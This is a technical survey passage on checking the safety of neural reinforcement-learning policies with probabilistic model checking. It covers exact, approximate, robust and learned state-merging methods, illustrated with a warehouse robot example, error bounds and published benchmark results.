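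The 2023 measurements on MDPs are similarly mixed. For a shared coin-flipping protocol, merging cut the total checking time by a factor of about ten, and the quotient had less than a tenth of the original states. For the address-assignment protocol, about 40 per cent of the states remained and the original was quick to solve, so merging saved no time overall, even in the best order.

Most of these models describe protocols that people designed from identical parts, such as stations, clients or processes, so large savings are expected. They are little evidence of how much merging would shrink a chain in which a neural network chooses the actions.

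### One small difference in the policy

Suppose the robot can drive slowly or fast, and in either aisle it crashes with probability 0.02 if it drives slowly and 0.03 if it drives fast. The aisles are bisimilar in the MDP because each offers the same two choices. After some further training, the network still drives slowly in the left aisle but now drives fast in the right one. The probabilities of moving into {crash} become 0 at the start, 0.02 in the left aisle and 0.03 in the right. The first round of splitting separates all three states, and the quotient is the original chain of five states. The failure probability is now

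$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.03 = 0.025.$$

It may be tempting to merge the aisles in the MDP first and apply the policy afterwards. But the policy has no single action for the merged aisle. If we use its action in the left aisle, we get a failure probability of 0.02, which is too low. Merging first is valid only if, for any two merged states $s$ and $t$ and every class $C$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s,a,C) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid t)\,P(t,a,C).$$

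The policy has to behave alike in all the states we merge. If it doesn't, the merged MDP still gives correct bounds, since no policy can do better than 0.02 or worse than 0.03. But these bounds would be the same for any other network.

Ordinary training does not ensure that a network satisfies this condition. In the obstacle task, swapping the two obstacles should make no difference if they move by the same rules, so merging each pair of swapped states could nearly halve the million states of the 10×10 grid. But if the network receives the obstacles' positions in a fixed order, it may choose a different action after the swap.

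Merging helps least when a policy chooses its actions at random. Suppose a network gives "slow" a score of 0 in both aisles, and "fast" a score of 1.000 in the left aisle and 1.001 in the right. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of 0.7311 and 0.7313 for driving fast, so the aisles don't merge. A deterministic policy with the same scores would drive fast in both aisles, and they would merge. Besides reaching fewer states, a deterministic policy therefore allows more of them to merge.

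Differences between states also spread backwards to the states that lead to them. For example, a policy might act the same way in two identical corridors of 100 cells, except in the last cell. The two last cells then can't be merged. The cells before them now lead to different classes, so they can't be merged either, and this continues back to the entrance, preventing all 100 merges.

A finite horizon limits this effect. Kamaleson, Parker and Rowe (2016), in *Finite-Horizon Bisimulation Minimisation for Probabilistic Systems*, define a version of bisimulation that preserves only PCTL properties with a bounded number of steps. With 20 steps left, a robot near the corridor entrance can't reach the last cell, so the difference there doesn't prevent merging the entrances.

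Ordinary partition refinement needs the whole chain as input, even when many states merge. On the 10×10 obstacle grid, building the chain took almost 14 times as long as solving it, so even instant merging would have saved less than 7 per cent of the total time. Merging could help more where memory is the limit, as on the 12×12 grid, but the algorithm must first fit the whole chain in memory.

### Removing states instead of merging them

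*Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, published in September 2026, argues that bisimulation is often too strict for realistic chains and proposes a method that preserves the answer to only one property. If treating a path of several steps as a single step makes no difference to that property, the method replaces the path with one transition that has the same total probability. It can then remove any state that no longer has incoming transitions.

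This method works on the unequal aisles. To find the probability of ever crashing, we can replace the two routes to a crash with a direct transition of probability $0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.03 = 0.025$, and the two routes to the goal with one of probability 0.975. Three states remain, although bisimulation couldn't merge any of the original states. The arithmetic is the same as eliminating two unknowns from the linear equations, so the method does part of the solver's computation in advance.

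On the largest test model, a circuit made of unreliable components, shortcutting cut the number of states from 18.8 million to 7.9 million and the total time from 1,065 seconds to 493. Bisimulation cut the time only to 1,058 seconds. The paper's headline 18-fold speedup, on a contract-signing model, apparently came from simplifying the labels and the property before calling the model checker, since the tool was just as fast with shortcutting switched off.

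Shortcutting can also make the problem larger. Removing a state with 100 incoming and 100 outgoing transitions deletes 200 transitions but may create 10,000. In a leader election model, removing just 17 states increased the number of transitions from 5,268 to 132,103, and the total time rose from 0.04 to 0.44 seconds. Shortcutting is poorly suited to requirements with a horizon because a shortcut changes the number of steps, and it removed no states for either of the two such requirements it was tried on. The method needs the full chain as input, so for a neural policy it doesn't reduce the number of queries to the network.

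### Building symmetry into the policy

If training doesn't produce a policy that acts alike in equivalent states, the design of the network can guarantee it. Take $n$ identical robots that share a warehouse. A permutation $\sigma$ swaps the robots' positions in a state $s$ to give $\sigma s$, and swaps their moves in a joint action $a$ to give $\sigma a$. The environment is symmetric if swapping the robots changes none of its probabilities or labels. The policy is equivariant if

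$$\pi(\sigma a \mid \sigma s) = \pi(a \mid s).$$

If both conditions hold for every permutation, the induced chain satisfies $P_\pi(\sigma s, \sigma s') = P_\pi(s,s')$. States that differ only in which robot is in which position are then bisimilar, whatever the network's weights. One way to get such a policy is to give every robot the same network, whose inputs are that robot's own position and a sum over the other robots, since a sum doesn't depend on their order.

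If each robot can be in any of $k$ situations, there are $k^n$ states before merging. Afterwards, only the number of robots in each situation matters, which leaves

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}$$

states. When $k$ is much larger than $n$, the saving approaches $n!$, the number of ways to order the robots. It is smaller when robots often share a situation, because swapping two such robots gives the same state again.

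The file-sharing model illustrates the formula, though it has no neural policy. Each client has 32 possible situations, so two, three and four clients give 1,024, 32,768 and 1,048,576 states. Symmetry reduction left 528, 5,984 and 52,360 states, exactly as the formula predicts. It therefore reduced the state count by factors of 1.9, 5.5 and 20, compared with 2, 6 and 24 for the factorials of the numbers of clients. Bisimulation reduced the largest model further, to 792 states, most likely because the pieces of the file are interchangeable too. It took 10.2 seconds, compared with 1.2 for symmetry reduction, but symmetry reduction had the advantage of symmetries specified by hand.

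Symmetry is useful for neural policies mainly because it can also reduce the work of building the state space. A tool can put the robots' positions in a standard order before it checks whether a state is new, so it queries the network only once for each group of equivalent states. For three robots on 100 cells, this reduces a million states to 171,700. For five robots, it reduces ten billion to about 92 million, which is still far more than the roughly three million states in COOL-MC's largest chain, described in the previous section.

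The symmetry has to be exact and include the software around the network. COOL-MC's alphabetical rule for unavailable actions could choose "left" in two mirror-image states, when symmetry requires "left" in one and "right" in the other. Adding the same numbers in a different order can also change the rounding, and so change which of two nearly tied actions the policy chooses. A tool that puts every state in a standard order avoids both problems, but only if the deployed policy does the same.

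An MDP homomorphism extends the idea beyond permutations. It maps each state $s$ of the full MDP to a state $f(s)$ of a smaller one with the same labels, and each action $a$ available in $s$ to an action $g_s(a)$ of the smaller MDP, such that

$$P'(f(s), g_s(a), x) = \sum_{s' : f(s') = x} P(s,a,s')$$

for every state $x$ of the smaller MDP. The action map may depend on the state, so "turn left" in one aisle can correspond to "turn right" in its mirror image. We can train a network on the smaller MDP and translate its choices back to the full one, where it then acts alike in equivalent states by construction. Its failure probability in the smaller MDP is exactly its failure probability in the full one. The difficulty is finding a useful map, since a single charging station in one corner of the warehouse may be enough to break the symmetry.

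### Quotients without a list of states

Several methods merge states without listing them first. Dehnert, Katoen and Parker, in *SMT-Based Bisimulation Minimisation of Markov Models* (2013), compute the quotient (the merged model) directly from the original model's rules. Their method describes each class with a formula, such as "the counter is 3 and the message has failed", which may cover billions of states. To split a class, it uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The solver finds every combination of classes that a rule's random outcomes can lead to from a state in the class. The method then separates states that have different probabilities of reaching those classes.

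This method handles probabilities exactly, and it can succeed where listing every state is impractical. For a Crowds model with 20 honest members and 20 routes, Dehnert and colleagues gave up on building the full chain after a week on a cluster with 196 gigabytes of memory. Their tool produced the 313-state quotient in 56 seconds. With 500 members, it took about 30 hours and again found 313 states.

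To use it on a neural policy, we would have to write the network into the rules as formulas. This is possible in principle for ReLU networks, which are linear within each on-off pattern of their units, but there may be far too many patterns. The prototype was also limited to linear arithmetic on whole numbers. Even a perfect solver wouldn't help if the network acted differently in so many places that the smallest quotient was enormous.

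*Symblicit algorithms for optimal strategy synthesis in monotonic Markov decision processes* (Bohy, Bruyère and Raskin, 2014) builds on another method that handles probabilities. The method stores the MDP in compressed form, fixes a policy, merges the states of the induced chain while they are still compressed, and lists individual states only for the quotient, which it then solves. Merging after the policy is fixed is the right order for verifying a given policy. However, the algorithm computes its own policies and keeps them compressed. A neural policy would first need a compressed description, and it may not have a short one.

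Bisimulation learning finds the classes from examples. In *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025), a decision tree assigns each state to a class. The algorithm fits the tree to a sample of transitions, then an SMT solver searches the entire state space for a transition that violates the definition of bisimulation. If the solver finds one, the algorithm adds it to the sample and fits the tree again. If there are none, the tree defines a proven quotient, even when the system has infinitely many states.

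Earlier versions of bisimulation learning worked only on deterministic systems. The 2025 version allows a state to have several possible successors but doesn't give them probabilities. Because a crash is possible in both of the robot's aisles, it could merge them even if the risks were 0.02 and 0.03. A verifier can use the quotient to prove that a policy never crashes, but not that it crashes with probability at most 0.05. The quotient also doesn't record how many steps a run spends within a class, so it doesn't preserve requirements with a horizon.

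Hong and colleagues combine learning with probabilities. They generalise from small instances of a system to a candidate bisimulation for instances of every size, then check the candidate automatically. One example is the dining cryptographers protocol, in which a group computes a joint result from secret bits without revealing anyone's bit. The proof covers any number of participants from three upwards, which listing states could not do. It shows that an observer can't distinguish certain starting states, but it doesn't compute a failure probability. The method also requires states to be strings of symbols, with transitions simple enough for a finite automaton to recognise, which suits protocols much better than neural networks.

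## What is lost when the merged states are only nearly equivalent?

If the network drives the robot slowly in the left aisle and fast in the right, the crash probabilities are 0.02 and 0.03, so the two aisles are no longer equivalent. We could still merge them and accept a small error. Whether we can then prove anything about the robot depends on what the merged state records about that error and how long the robot runs.

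### Ten trips with a merged aisle

The policy chooses each aisle half the time, so the true risk is 0.025 per trip. Over ten independent trips, the probability of at least one crash is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 0.224.

Suppose the merged aisle keeps both crash probabilities, as the interval from 0.02 to 0.03. This makes the model a small interval MDP, meaning an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within given intervals. Using the lower end throughout and then the upper end gives

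$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.183 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.263.$$

The true value lies between these bounds, and it would do so however the policy divided its trips between the aisles.

If the merged aisle instead stores the average, 0.025, the answer is 0.224, which is exactly right, but only because the average happens to weight the aisles as the policy does. Suppose more training makes the robot turn right on 90 per cent of its trips. The true risk rises to 0.029 per trip and 0.255 over ten trips, while the merged aisle still gives 0.224. The robot would then wrongly pass a check that the ten-trip risk is at most 0.25. It would not pass if the merged aisle stored the interval, because the upper bound of 0.263 is above that limit.

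Using the correct weights would avoid the problem, but they depend on how often the policy visits each of the merged states, which is part of what the analysis is meant to determine.

### Near-equivalence one step at a time

The best-known definition of "nearly equivalent" is ε-bisimulation, which Desharnais, Laviolette and Tracol introduced in 2008. Take a relation $R$ that relates every state to itself and works in both directions. For a set of states $A$, let $R(A)$ be all the states related to some member of $A$. The relation is an ε-bisimulation if any two related states $s$ and $t$ carry the same labels and satisfy

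$$P(s,A) \le P(t,R(A)) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every set of states } A.$$

If $s$ moves into some set of states with a given probability, $t$ moves into related states with a probability at most $\varepsilon$ lower. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives ordinary bisimulation. The robot's aisles are ε-bisimilar with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

For a horizon of $k$ steps, the failure probabilities of two ε-bisimilar states satisfy

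$$|p_k(s) - p_k(t)| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

We can run the system from both states side by side, coordinating the random outcomes to keep the two runs related. Each step breaks the relation with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the runs are still related after $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$.

A robot that always turns left and one that always turns right differ by 0.080 over ten trips. Only one step per trip can cause a mismatch, so the bound on this difference is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 0.096, which is fairly close to the actual value. The bound rises to 0.63 over 100 such steps and exceeds 0.9999 over 1,000. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain in which the difference equals the bound, so no better general formula is possible.

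The exact definition of near-equivalence matters. A similar definition compares the probabilities of moving into a set of states only when that set already contains every state related to one of its members. Spork and colleagues show that this definition can count two states as nearly equivalent even when they behave completely differently, because a long chain of slightly different states elsewhere in the model joins their successors into one set.

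### Why there is no single best quotient

If a third aisle has a crash probability of 0.04 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the 0.02 aisle is related to the 0.03 aisle, and the 0.03 aisle to the 0.04 aisle. But the 0.02 and 0.04 aisles are not related, because they differ by 0.02. ε-bisimilarity is therefore not transitive, and the errors add up along a chain. With 101 aisles whose crash probabilities rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, every neighbouring pair is related, although the first aisle is safe and the last always causes a crash.

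The groups in a quotient can't overlap, so we can merge the first two of the three aisles or the last two, but not both pairs, and neither choice is better. This choice never arises with exact bisimulation, which is why partition refinement can find the smallest quotient quickly.

*Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (Kiefer and Tang, 2021) shows that the approximate problem is much harder than the exact one. The method changes the transition probabilities out of each state by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, counting both increases and decreases, and then takes the exact quotient of the changed chain. Deciding whether this can produce a quotient of a given size is NP-complete, even when that size is five states. Spork and colleagues prove that deciding whether some transitive $\varepsilon$-bisimulation relates two given states is also NP-complete.

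$\varepsilon$-bisimilar states aren't always safe to merge. Kiefer and Tang give an example in which merging one such pair requires changing some state's probabilities by more than a quarter, however small $\varepsilon$ is, even though merging a different pair in the same chain requires a change of only $\varepsilon$.

Their practical method gives up on finding the smallest quotient:

1. Compute the exact quotient.
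2. Split the states into groups as in partition refinement, but let a state join a group if its probabilities of moving into the current groups differ from those of each member by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon_2$ in total.
3. Replace each group with one state that has the average of its members' probabilities.
4. Repeat until nothing more merges.

After $i$ rounds, the result is the exact quotient of a chain that differs from the original by at most $i\varepsilon_2$ per state. Each original state is therefore ε-bisimilar to its merged state with $\varepsilon = i\varepsilon_2/2$, which bounds the error even though the method uses averages. For the robot, replacing 0.02 and 0.03 with 0.025 changes each aisle's probabilities by 0.01 in total, because the chance of reaching the goal changes too. The aisles are therefore ε-bisimilar to the merged aisle with $\varepsilon = 0.005$. Over ten trips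 the error is at most $1 - 0.995^{10}$, or 0.049, so the answer is 0.224 ± 0.049. This interval is slightly wider than the one from 0.183 to 0.263, but it is also proven.

Kiefer and Tang tested the method by disturbing the probabilities of known models and trying to recover the original quotient. A model of a file-transfer protocol had 1,349 states and an exact quotient with 647 states. After a disturbance of about 0.0001 per state, exact merging left 961 states. The approximate method recovered the 647 states with a tolerance of 0.001 or 0.01.

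With a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm merged too many states, leaving 196. The error bound still holds, but over 100 steps it is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 0.994, so it rules out almost nothing. A small quotient is therefore no evidence that the approximation is good. The result can also depend on the order in which the algorithm considers states. In a small example, one order merged three states into one and another merged none.

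### A small error can become total

Suppose a parked robot never crashes and a patrolling robot crashes with probability 0.001 at each step. Both are labeled "safe" until a crash happens, and they are ε-bisimilar with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The patrolling robot crashes within 100 steps with probability 0.095 and within 1,000 steps with probability 0.63. With no limit on the number of steps, it crashes with probability 1, while the parked robot still crashes with probability 0. This is the largest possible difference, and it remains the same for any smaller positive $\varepsilon$, although the crash takes longer to happen on average.

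The bisimulation pseudometric, which Desharnais and colleagues introduced in 1999, measures the difference over the whole run. It depends on couplings. A coupling of two states is a way of drawing a next state for each of them together, without changing either state's own probabilities. The distance $\delta(s,t)$ is 1 if the labels differ. Otherwise it is the average distance between the next states under the best coupling:

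$$\delta(s,t) = \min_{\omega} \sum_{u,v} \omega(u,v)\,\delta(u,v),$$

where $\omega(u,v)$ is the probability of drawing $u$ and $v$ together. If these equations have several solutions, $\delta$ is the smallest. It is a "pseudometric" because different states can have distance 0, which happens exactly when they are bisimilar.

The distance equals the smallest achievable probability that the two runs ever reach states with different labels, so it limits how much their probabilities of eventual failure can differ. The distance is 0.01 for the two aisles. For the parked and patrolling robots, it satisfies $\delta = 0.999\,\delta + 0.001$, so $\delta = 1$.

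There is also a way to get a useful bound from ε-bisimulation without a fixed horizon. First, give a separate label to every state from which failure is impossible. The parked robot then has a different label from the patrolling one, so the two are no longer related. If $N$ is the number of steps until a run either fails or reaches a state with the new label, then for any ε-bisimilar states $s$ and $t$,

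$$|p(s) - p(t)| \le \varepsilon \cdot \mathbb{E}_s[N],$$

where $p$ is the probability of ever failing and $\mathbb{E}_s[N]$ is the average of $N$ from $s$. Spork and colleagues credit this result to work on control by Haesaert and colleagues, and show that it can't be improved in general.

For example, suppose two robots each end their trips with probability 0.1 at each step, including a crash probability of 0.001 for one and 0.002 for the other. Trips last ten steps on average, so the bound is $0.001 \times 10 = 0.01$. The robots' true probabilities of crashing during a trip are 0.01 and 0.02, which differ by exactly that much. Approximate merging therefore suits tasks that end soon much better than tasks that continue indefinitely.

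### What discounting hides

Reinforcement learning usually handles long runs with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies a reward or penalty received $n$ steps from now by $\gamma^n$. The value of a state is the expected discounted total. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, brought the bisimulation metric into this setting. In its usual form, the distance is the solution of

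$$d(s,t) = \max_a \big(|r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + \gamma\,W_d(s,t,a)\big),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $W_d(s,t,a)$ is the average distance between the next states after action $a$, under the best coupling. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the reason for there being only one solution: applying the right-hand side to two candidate metrics shrinks the gap between them by at least a factor of $\gamma$.

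The main guarantee is that $|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$, where $V^*$ is the best value that any policy can achieve. This does not bound the difference in value under the policy we want to verify. The two aisles have distance 0 because they offer the same choices, even when the network drives fast in only one of them. To verify a given policy, we need a distance that uses the policy's own rewards and transition probabilities instead of the maximum over actions. Castro proposed one in 2020, and it bounds the difference in that policy's value between two states.

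Merging brings in a further factor. Suppose we merge states that are at most $\eta$ apart under the fixed-policy metric, and give each merged state the average rewards and transitions of its members. Let $E$ be the largest resulting error in value. For any state, averaging over the group contributes at most $\eta$, and errors at the next states contribute at most $\gamma E$. Therefore $E \le \eta + \gamma E$, and so

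$$E \le \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error may be 100 times the distance between the merged states. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, we could merge only states within 0.0001 of each other.

The bound becomes useless as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but lowering $\gamma$ changes the question. If a crash carries a penalty of 1, the patrolling robot's discounted score with $\gamma = 0.99$ is

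$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 0.99^n \times 0.999^{n-1} \times 0.001 \approx 0.09.$$

The parked robot scores 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that is certain to crash would meet a requirement that the discounted score be at most 0.1. The same robot scores 0.50 with $\gamma = 0.999$ and 0.91 with $\gamma = 0.9999$. The score equals the probability of crashing before a random stopping time, which averages about 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. If the robot will run for about that long, the discounted guarantee is meaningful. If it will run for years, we should state a horizon or use the undiscounted probability.

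*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) extends these metrics to the undiscounted case, $\gamma = 1$, where the equation for $d$ may have infinitely many solutions. It defines the distance through a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action that should expose a difference, and a matcher answers with an action from the other state and a coupling of the next states. The challenger collects the difference in rewards, and the game continues from the next pair. The distance is the challenger's total when both players play optimally. It is unique, though it can be infinite. When the two states' best achievable total rewards are finite, they differ by at most this distance. The paper also bounds the error of planning with merged states, which removes one reason for discounting a safety problem.

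### When the probabilities themselves are estimates

So far we have assumed that the original probabilities are exact. We can compute a policy network's probabilities, but we usually estimate the environment's from data. Suppose the patrolling robot never crashed during data collection, so its crash probability in the model is 0. Ordinary bisimulation then merges it with the parked robot, and the quotient is exact for the model. But if the true crash probability is even slightly above 0, the true distance between the two robots is 1 instead of 0.

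*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter equivalence to prevent this. Two states are robustly bisimilar if we can couple their runs so that both are certain to reach the same state at the same time. The runs can't diverge after that, so small errors have little time to build up. Two aisles that both have a crash probability of 0.02 pass this test because they lead to the same crash and goal states. The parked and patrolling robots fail it because each stays in its own state forever.

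Robust merging, the stricter test, can produce far larger quotients than ordinary merging. For one version of the Crowds anonymity protocol from the previous section, ordinary merging reduced 111,294 states to 81 in 0.2 seconds, while robust merging left 38,770 states and took 49 minutes. A file-transfer model of 1,349 states shrank to 10 with ordinary merging but only to 711 with robust merging. For most of the other protocols and algorithms tested, the two quotients were the same. Some of the largest reductions therefore depend on knowing the probabilities exactly, and a verifier has to test for this case by case.

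In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) prove that the distance between bisimilar states stays small under every small enough change exactly when the states are robustly bisimilar, so the test finds every such pair. They also cover states that were not bisimilar to begin with. In one example, two pairs of states both have distance 0.05, but a tiny change in the probabilities raises one distance slightly and the other to 1. A polynomial-time algorithm can tell these two kinds of pair apart, but it needs all the pairwise distances, and the models in the experiments had fewer than 200 states. How large a jump can be is still an open question.

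These results allow for changes that create new transitions. If we know which transitions are possible, the probability of eventual failure in a finite chain can't jump, because it solves linear equations whose solution varies smoothly with the transition probabilities. But when runs are long, small changes in those probabilities can still change the failure probability a lot.

### What an approximate abstraction still promises

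A general theory of which properties abstraction preserves so far exists only for exact merging. In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) treat safety conditions, value functions and bisimulation metrics as cases of one construction. They prove transfer theorems for maps that preserve the system's one-step behaviour exactly.

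The two main transfer theorems of Zhang and colleagues let us infer properties of the small model from the large one, but verification requires inferring properties of the large model from the small one. With an exact map, this also works for a condition such as "safe now and at every later step", because the small model is then an over-approximation. If the small model lacks even one transition to an unsafe state, however unlikely, this argument fails. Zhang and colleagues leave approximate maps to future work.

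Until there is such a theory, each approximate method needs its own error analysis, and the resulting guarantees fall into five groups. The table illustrates them with ten trips through the merged aisle.

| Guarantee | Example | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided bound | Between 0.183 and 0.263 | That the policy meets a requirement, or that it breaks one |
| One-sided bound | At most 0.263 | Only that the policy meets a requirement |
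| Bound on average | 0.224, with an average error of at most 0.05 over all starting positions | A claim about a typical start, but not about every start |
| Statistical bound | Between 0.096 and 0.335, with 98 per cent confidence | Either of the claims for a two-sided bound, with a stated chance of being wrong |
| None | 0.224 | Nothing |

A one-sided bound is enough for safety if it is an upper bound, unlike the lower bound that LLMChecker computes.

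A bound on the average error still allows large errors in a few states. For example, a one-step error that averages 0.001 over the states a policy visits may come from an error of 0.1 in 1 per cent of them. The probability of a mismatch within $k$ steps is still at most $0.001k$ for a typical run, but it may be far higher from a particular starting state. The bound also stops applying if the policy changes, because the new policy visits different states. These limits matter most for learned models of the environment, which are usually trained to reduce average error.

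The statistical row assumes about 26,500 recorded trips through each aisle, with crash rates of 2 and 3 per cent respectively. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, each estimate is within 0.01 of the truth with 99 per cent confidence. The merged interval therefore runs from 0.01 to 0.04.

Kiefer and Tang combine sampling with approximate merging in the same way, and their guarantee holds only if the estimates are good in every state at once. With 99 per cent confidence per state, the guaranteed probability that they all are is 0.72 for 32 states but only 0.05 for 300. For 300 states, taking about twice as many samples per state would raise the overall confidence to 99 per cent. But every state still needs its own samples, so a million states would need tens of billions at this accuracy. Kiefer and Tang found sampling impractical for their own models of 300 states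 or more.

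## What is proved when the abstraction itself is learned?

The approximate methods in the previous section need either known transition probabilities or separate samples from every state. A simulator of a robot with continuous positions and speeds provides neither. Instead, one can train a neural network to choose which states to merge, estimate the transition probabilities between the merged states from recorded runs, and verify the resulting small model. Researchers have done this for several standard control tasks. But the guarantee linking the small model to the real system holds only on average and with a stated confidence, and in the published experiments it is too loose to rule anything out.

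### Learning a model small enough to check

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start with a trained policy and an environment that they can run but not inspect. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Train a network, the encoder $\phi$, to map each state $s$ to one of a limited number of latent states $\phi(s)$, each a short string of bits.
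3. At the same time, train a latent MDP, which predicts the next latent state and the reward, and a distilled policy, which imitates the original policy but sees only the latent state.
4. Verify the distilled policy in the latent MDP.

If the actions are continuous, such as the thrust of an engine, the method also learns a few latent actions and a decoder that turns them into real ones. The deployed controller therefore still contains neural networks, but the verifier never has to analyse their weights.

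Some bits of each latent state copy the original state's labels, such as "unsafe". A safe state and an unsafe state therefore never map to the same latent state, and any error in the failure probability must come from the learned transition probabilities.

### From measured losses to a guarantee

Two losses measure how well the latent MDP matches the environment. Both are averages over $\xi$, the long-run distribution of states and actions when the distilled policy runs in the real environment:

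$$L_R = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \xi}\,\big|R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|,$$

$$L_P = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \xi}\, D\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\ \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big).$$

$\bar R$ and $\bar P$ are the latent MDP's rewards and transition probabilities, and $\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the distribution we get by taking a real step and encoding the result. $D$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of latent states.

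These "local" losses come from DeepMDP, Gelada and colleagues' 2019 framework. As Delgrange and colleagues explain, DeepMDP bounded the bisimulation distance only through "global" losses, which cover the entire state space and are often infeasible to measure. It also assumed a deterministic environment. The 2021 paper proves bounds that use only the local losses and allow randomness.

Let $d$ be the discounted bisimulation distance under the distilled policy, which limits how much two states' discounted failure probabilities can differ. The average distance between a real state and its latent state satisfies

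$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \xi}\, d(s,\phi(s)) \le \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound follows from comparing the average distance, $A$, before and after one step. After the step, the real and latent systems are in different latent states with an average probability of at most $L_P$, and the distance is then at most 1. Otherwise, the remaining distance is between the next real state and its own latent state, which again averages $A$ because a step doesn't change the long-run distribution. Discounting multiplies both terms by $\gamma$, so $A \le \gamma(L_P + A)$, which rearranges to the bound.

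For two individual states $s_1$ and $s_2$ with the same latent state, the bound is

$$d(s_1,s_2) \le \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\xi(s_1)} + \frac{1}{\xi(s_2)}\right),$$

where $\xi(s)$ is the share of steps that the policy spends in $s$. A state with a small share can have a large error without raising the average much, so the bound has to divide by that share. In the version from 2023, which also covers rewards, $L_R + \gamma L_P$ takes the place of $\gamma L_P$ in both bounds.

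We can estimate $L_P$ by running the distilled policy and averaging $1 - \bar P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s),a)$ over the observed steps, where $s'$ is the observed next state. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 33,400 steps give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 99.5 per cent confidence. The number of steps needed doesn't depend on the number of states, as it would if we sampled each state separately.

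However, the proof treats the steps of a run as independent draws from the long-run distribution. A pendulum's position is a good predictor of its position a moment later, so 33,400 consecutive steps contain much less information than 33,400 independent ones. Sampling steps far apart would largely fix this but would need longer runs.

### Two ways to train the model

The 2021 method is called VAE-MDP because it uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. Its training objective has two parts. The distortion measures how badly the model reconstructs the states, actions and rewards from the latent states. The rate measures how far the encoded next state is from the latent MDP's prediction.

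The rate is a stand-in for the transition loss and uses a different measure of mismatch, so reducing it doesn't necessarily reduce the bound. The encoder can also lower the rate by sending almost every state to the same latent state, which makes the next latent state trivial to predict but the model useless. To prevent this "posterior collapse", Delgrange and colleagues ignored the rate at first and phased it in gradually, rewarded the encoder for using many latent states, and trained more often on rare or badly modelled transitions.

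The VAE-MDP also predicted each bit of the next latent state independently. Suppose a state leads to a goal half the time and to an unsafe state otherwise. With independent bits for "goal" and "unsafe", the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to both at once and 0.25 to neither. After training, the researchers had to re-estimate the probabilities by counting transitions over 200,000 simulated steps.

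*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) addressed all of these problems. The WAE-MDP predicts each bit given the earlier ones, and its objective includes both local losses directly. Another term compares the encoded transitions of the original policy with those that the latent MDP produces in the long run under the distilled policy. The comparisons use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Two extra networks estimate it during training. The method distilled policies up to ten times faster than its predecessor and avoided collapse without special measures.

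### What the numbers guarantee

The 2023 experiments used five standard control tasks and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound on the average error is 99 times the transition loss:

| Task | State variables | Latent states | Transition loss | Bound on average error | Discounted failure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
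| Swinging up a two-joint arm | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |

Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so bounds of 13 to 64 are uninformative. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.01, the transition loss would have to be about 0.0001. Even the lowest of the five losses, the lander's, is 1,300 times too high. The 2021 paper describes similar losses, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, as upper bounds on the average distance, but by its own inequality this is true only if $\gamma$ is at most 0.5.

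Delgrange and colleagues point out that the estimate can exceed the true loss because it counts the latent MDP's own randomness as error. If the real system flips a fair coin and the latent MDP predicts exactly that, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. This overestimate is unlikely to explain much of the values in the table, because only the starting position is random in the standard versions of the first four tasks, and the estimate equals the true loss for a deterministic step.

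Merging continuous states makes some loss almost unavoidable. Suppose the warehouse robot moves 10 centimetres per step across tiles one metre wide. It leaves its tile on one step in ten, so the best latent MDP says that it stays with probability 0.9. But the robot's exact position determines whether it stays. The distance $D$ is 0.1 on the steps when it stays and 0.9 when it leaves, which gives an average loss of

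$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

Tiles half as wide would raise the loss to 0.32, because the robot would cross a boundary twice as often. Using more latent states doesn't necessarily improve the bound.

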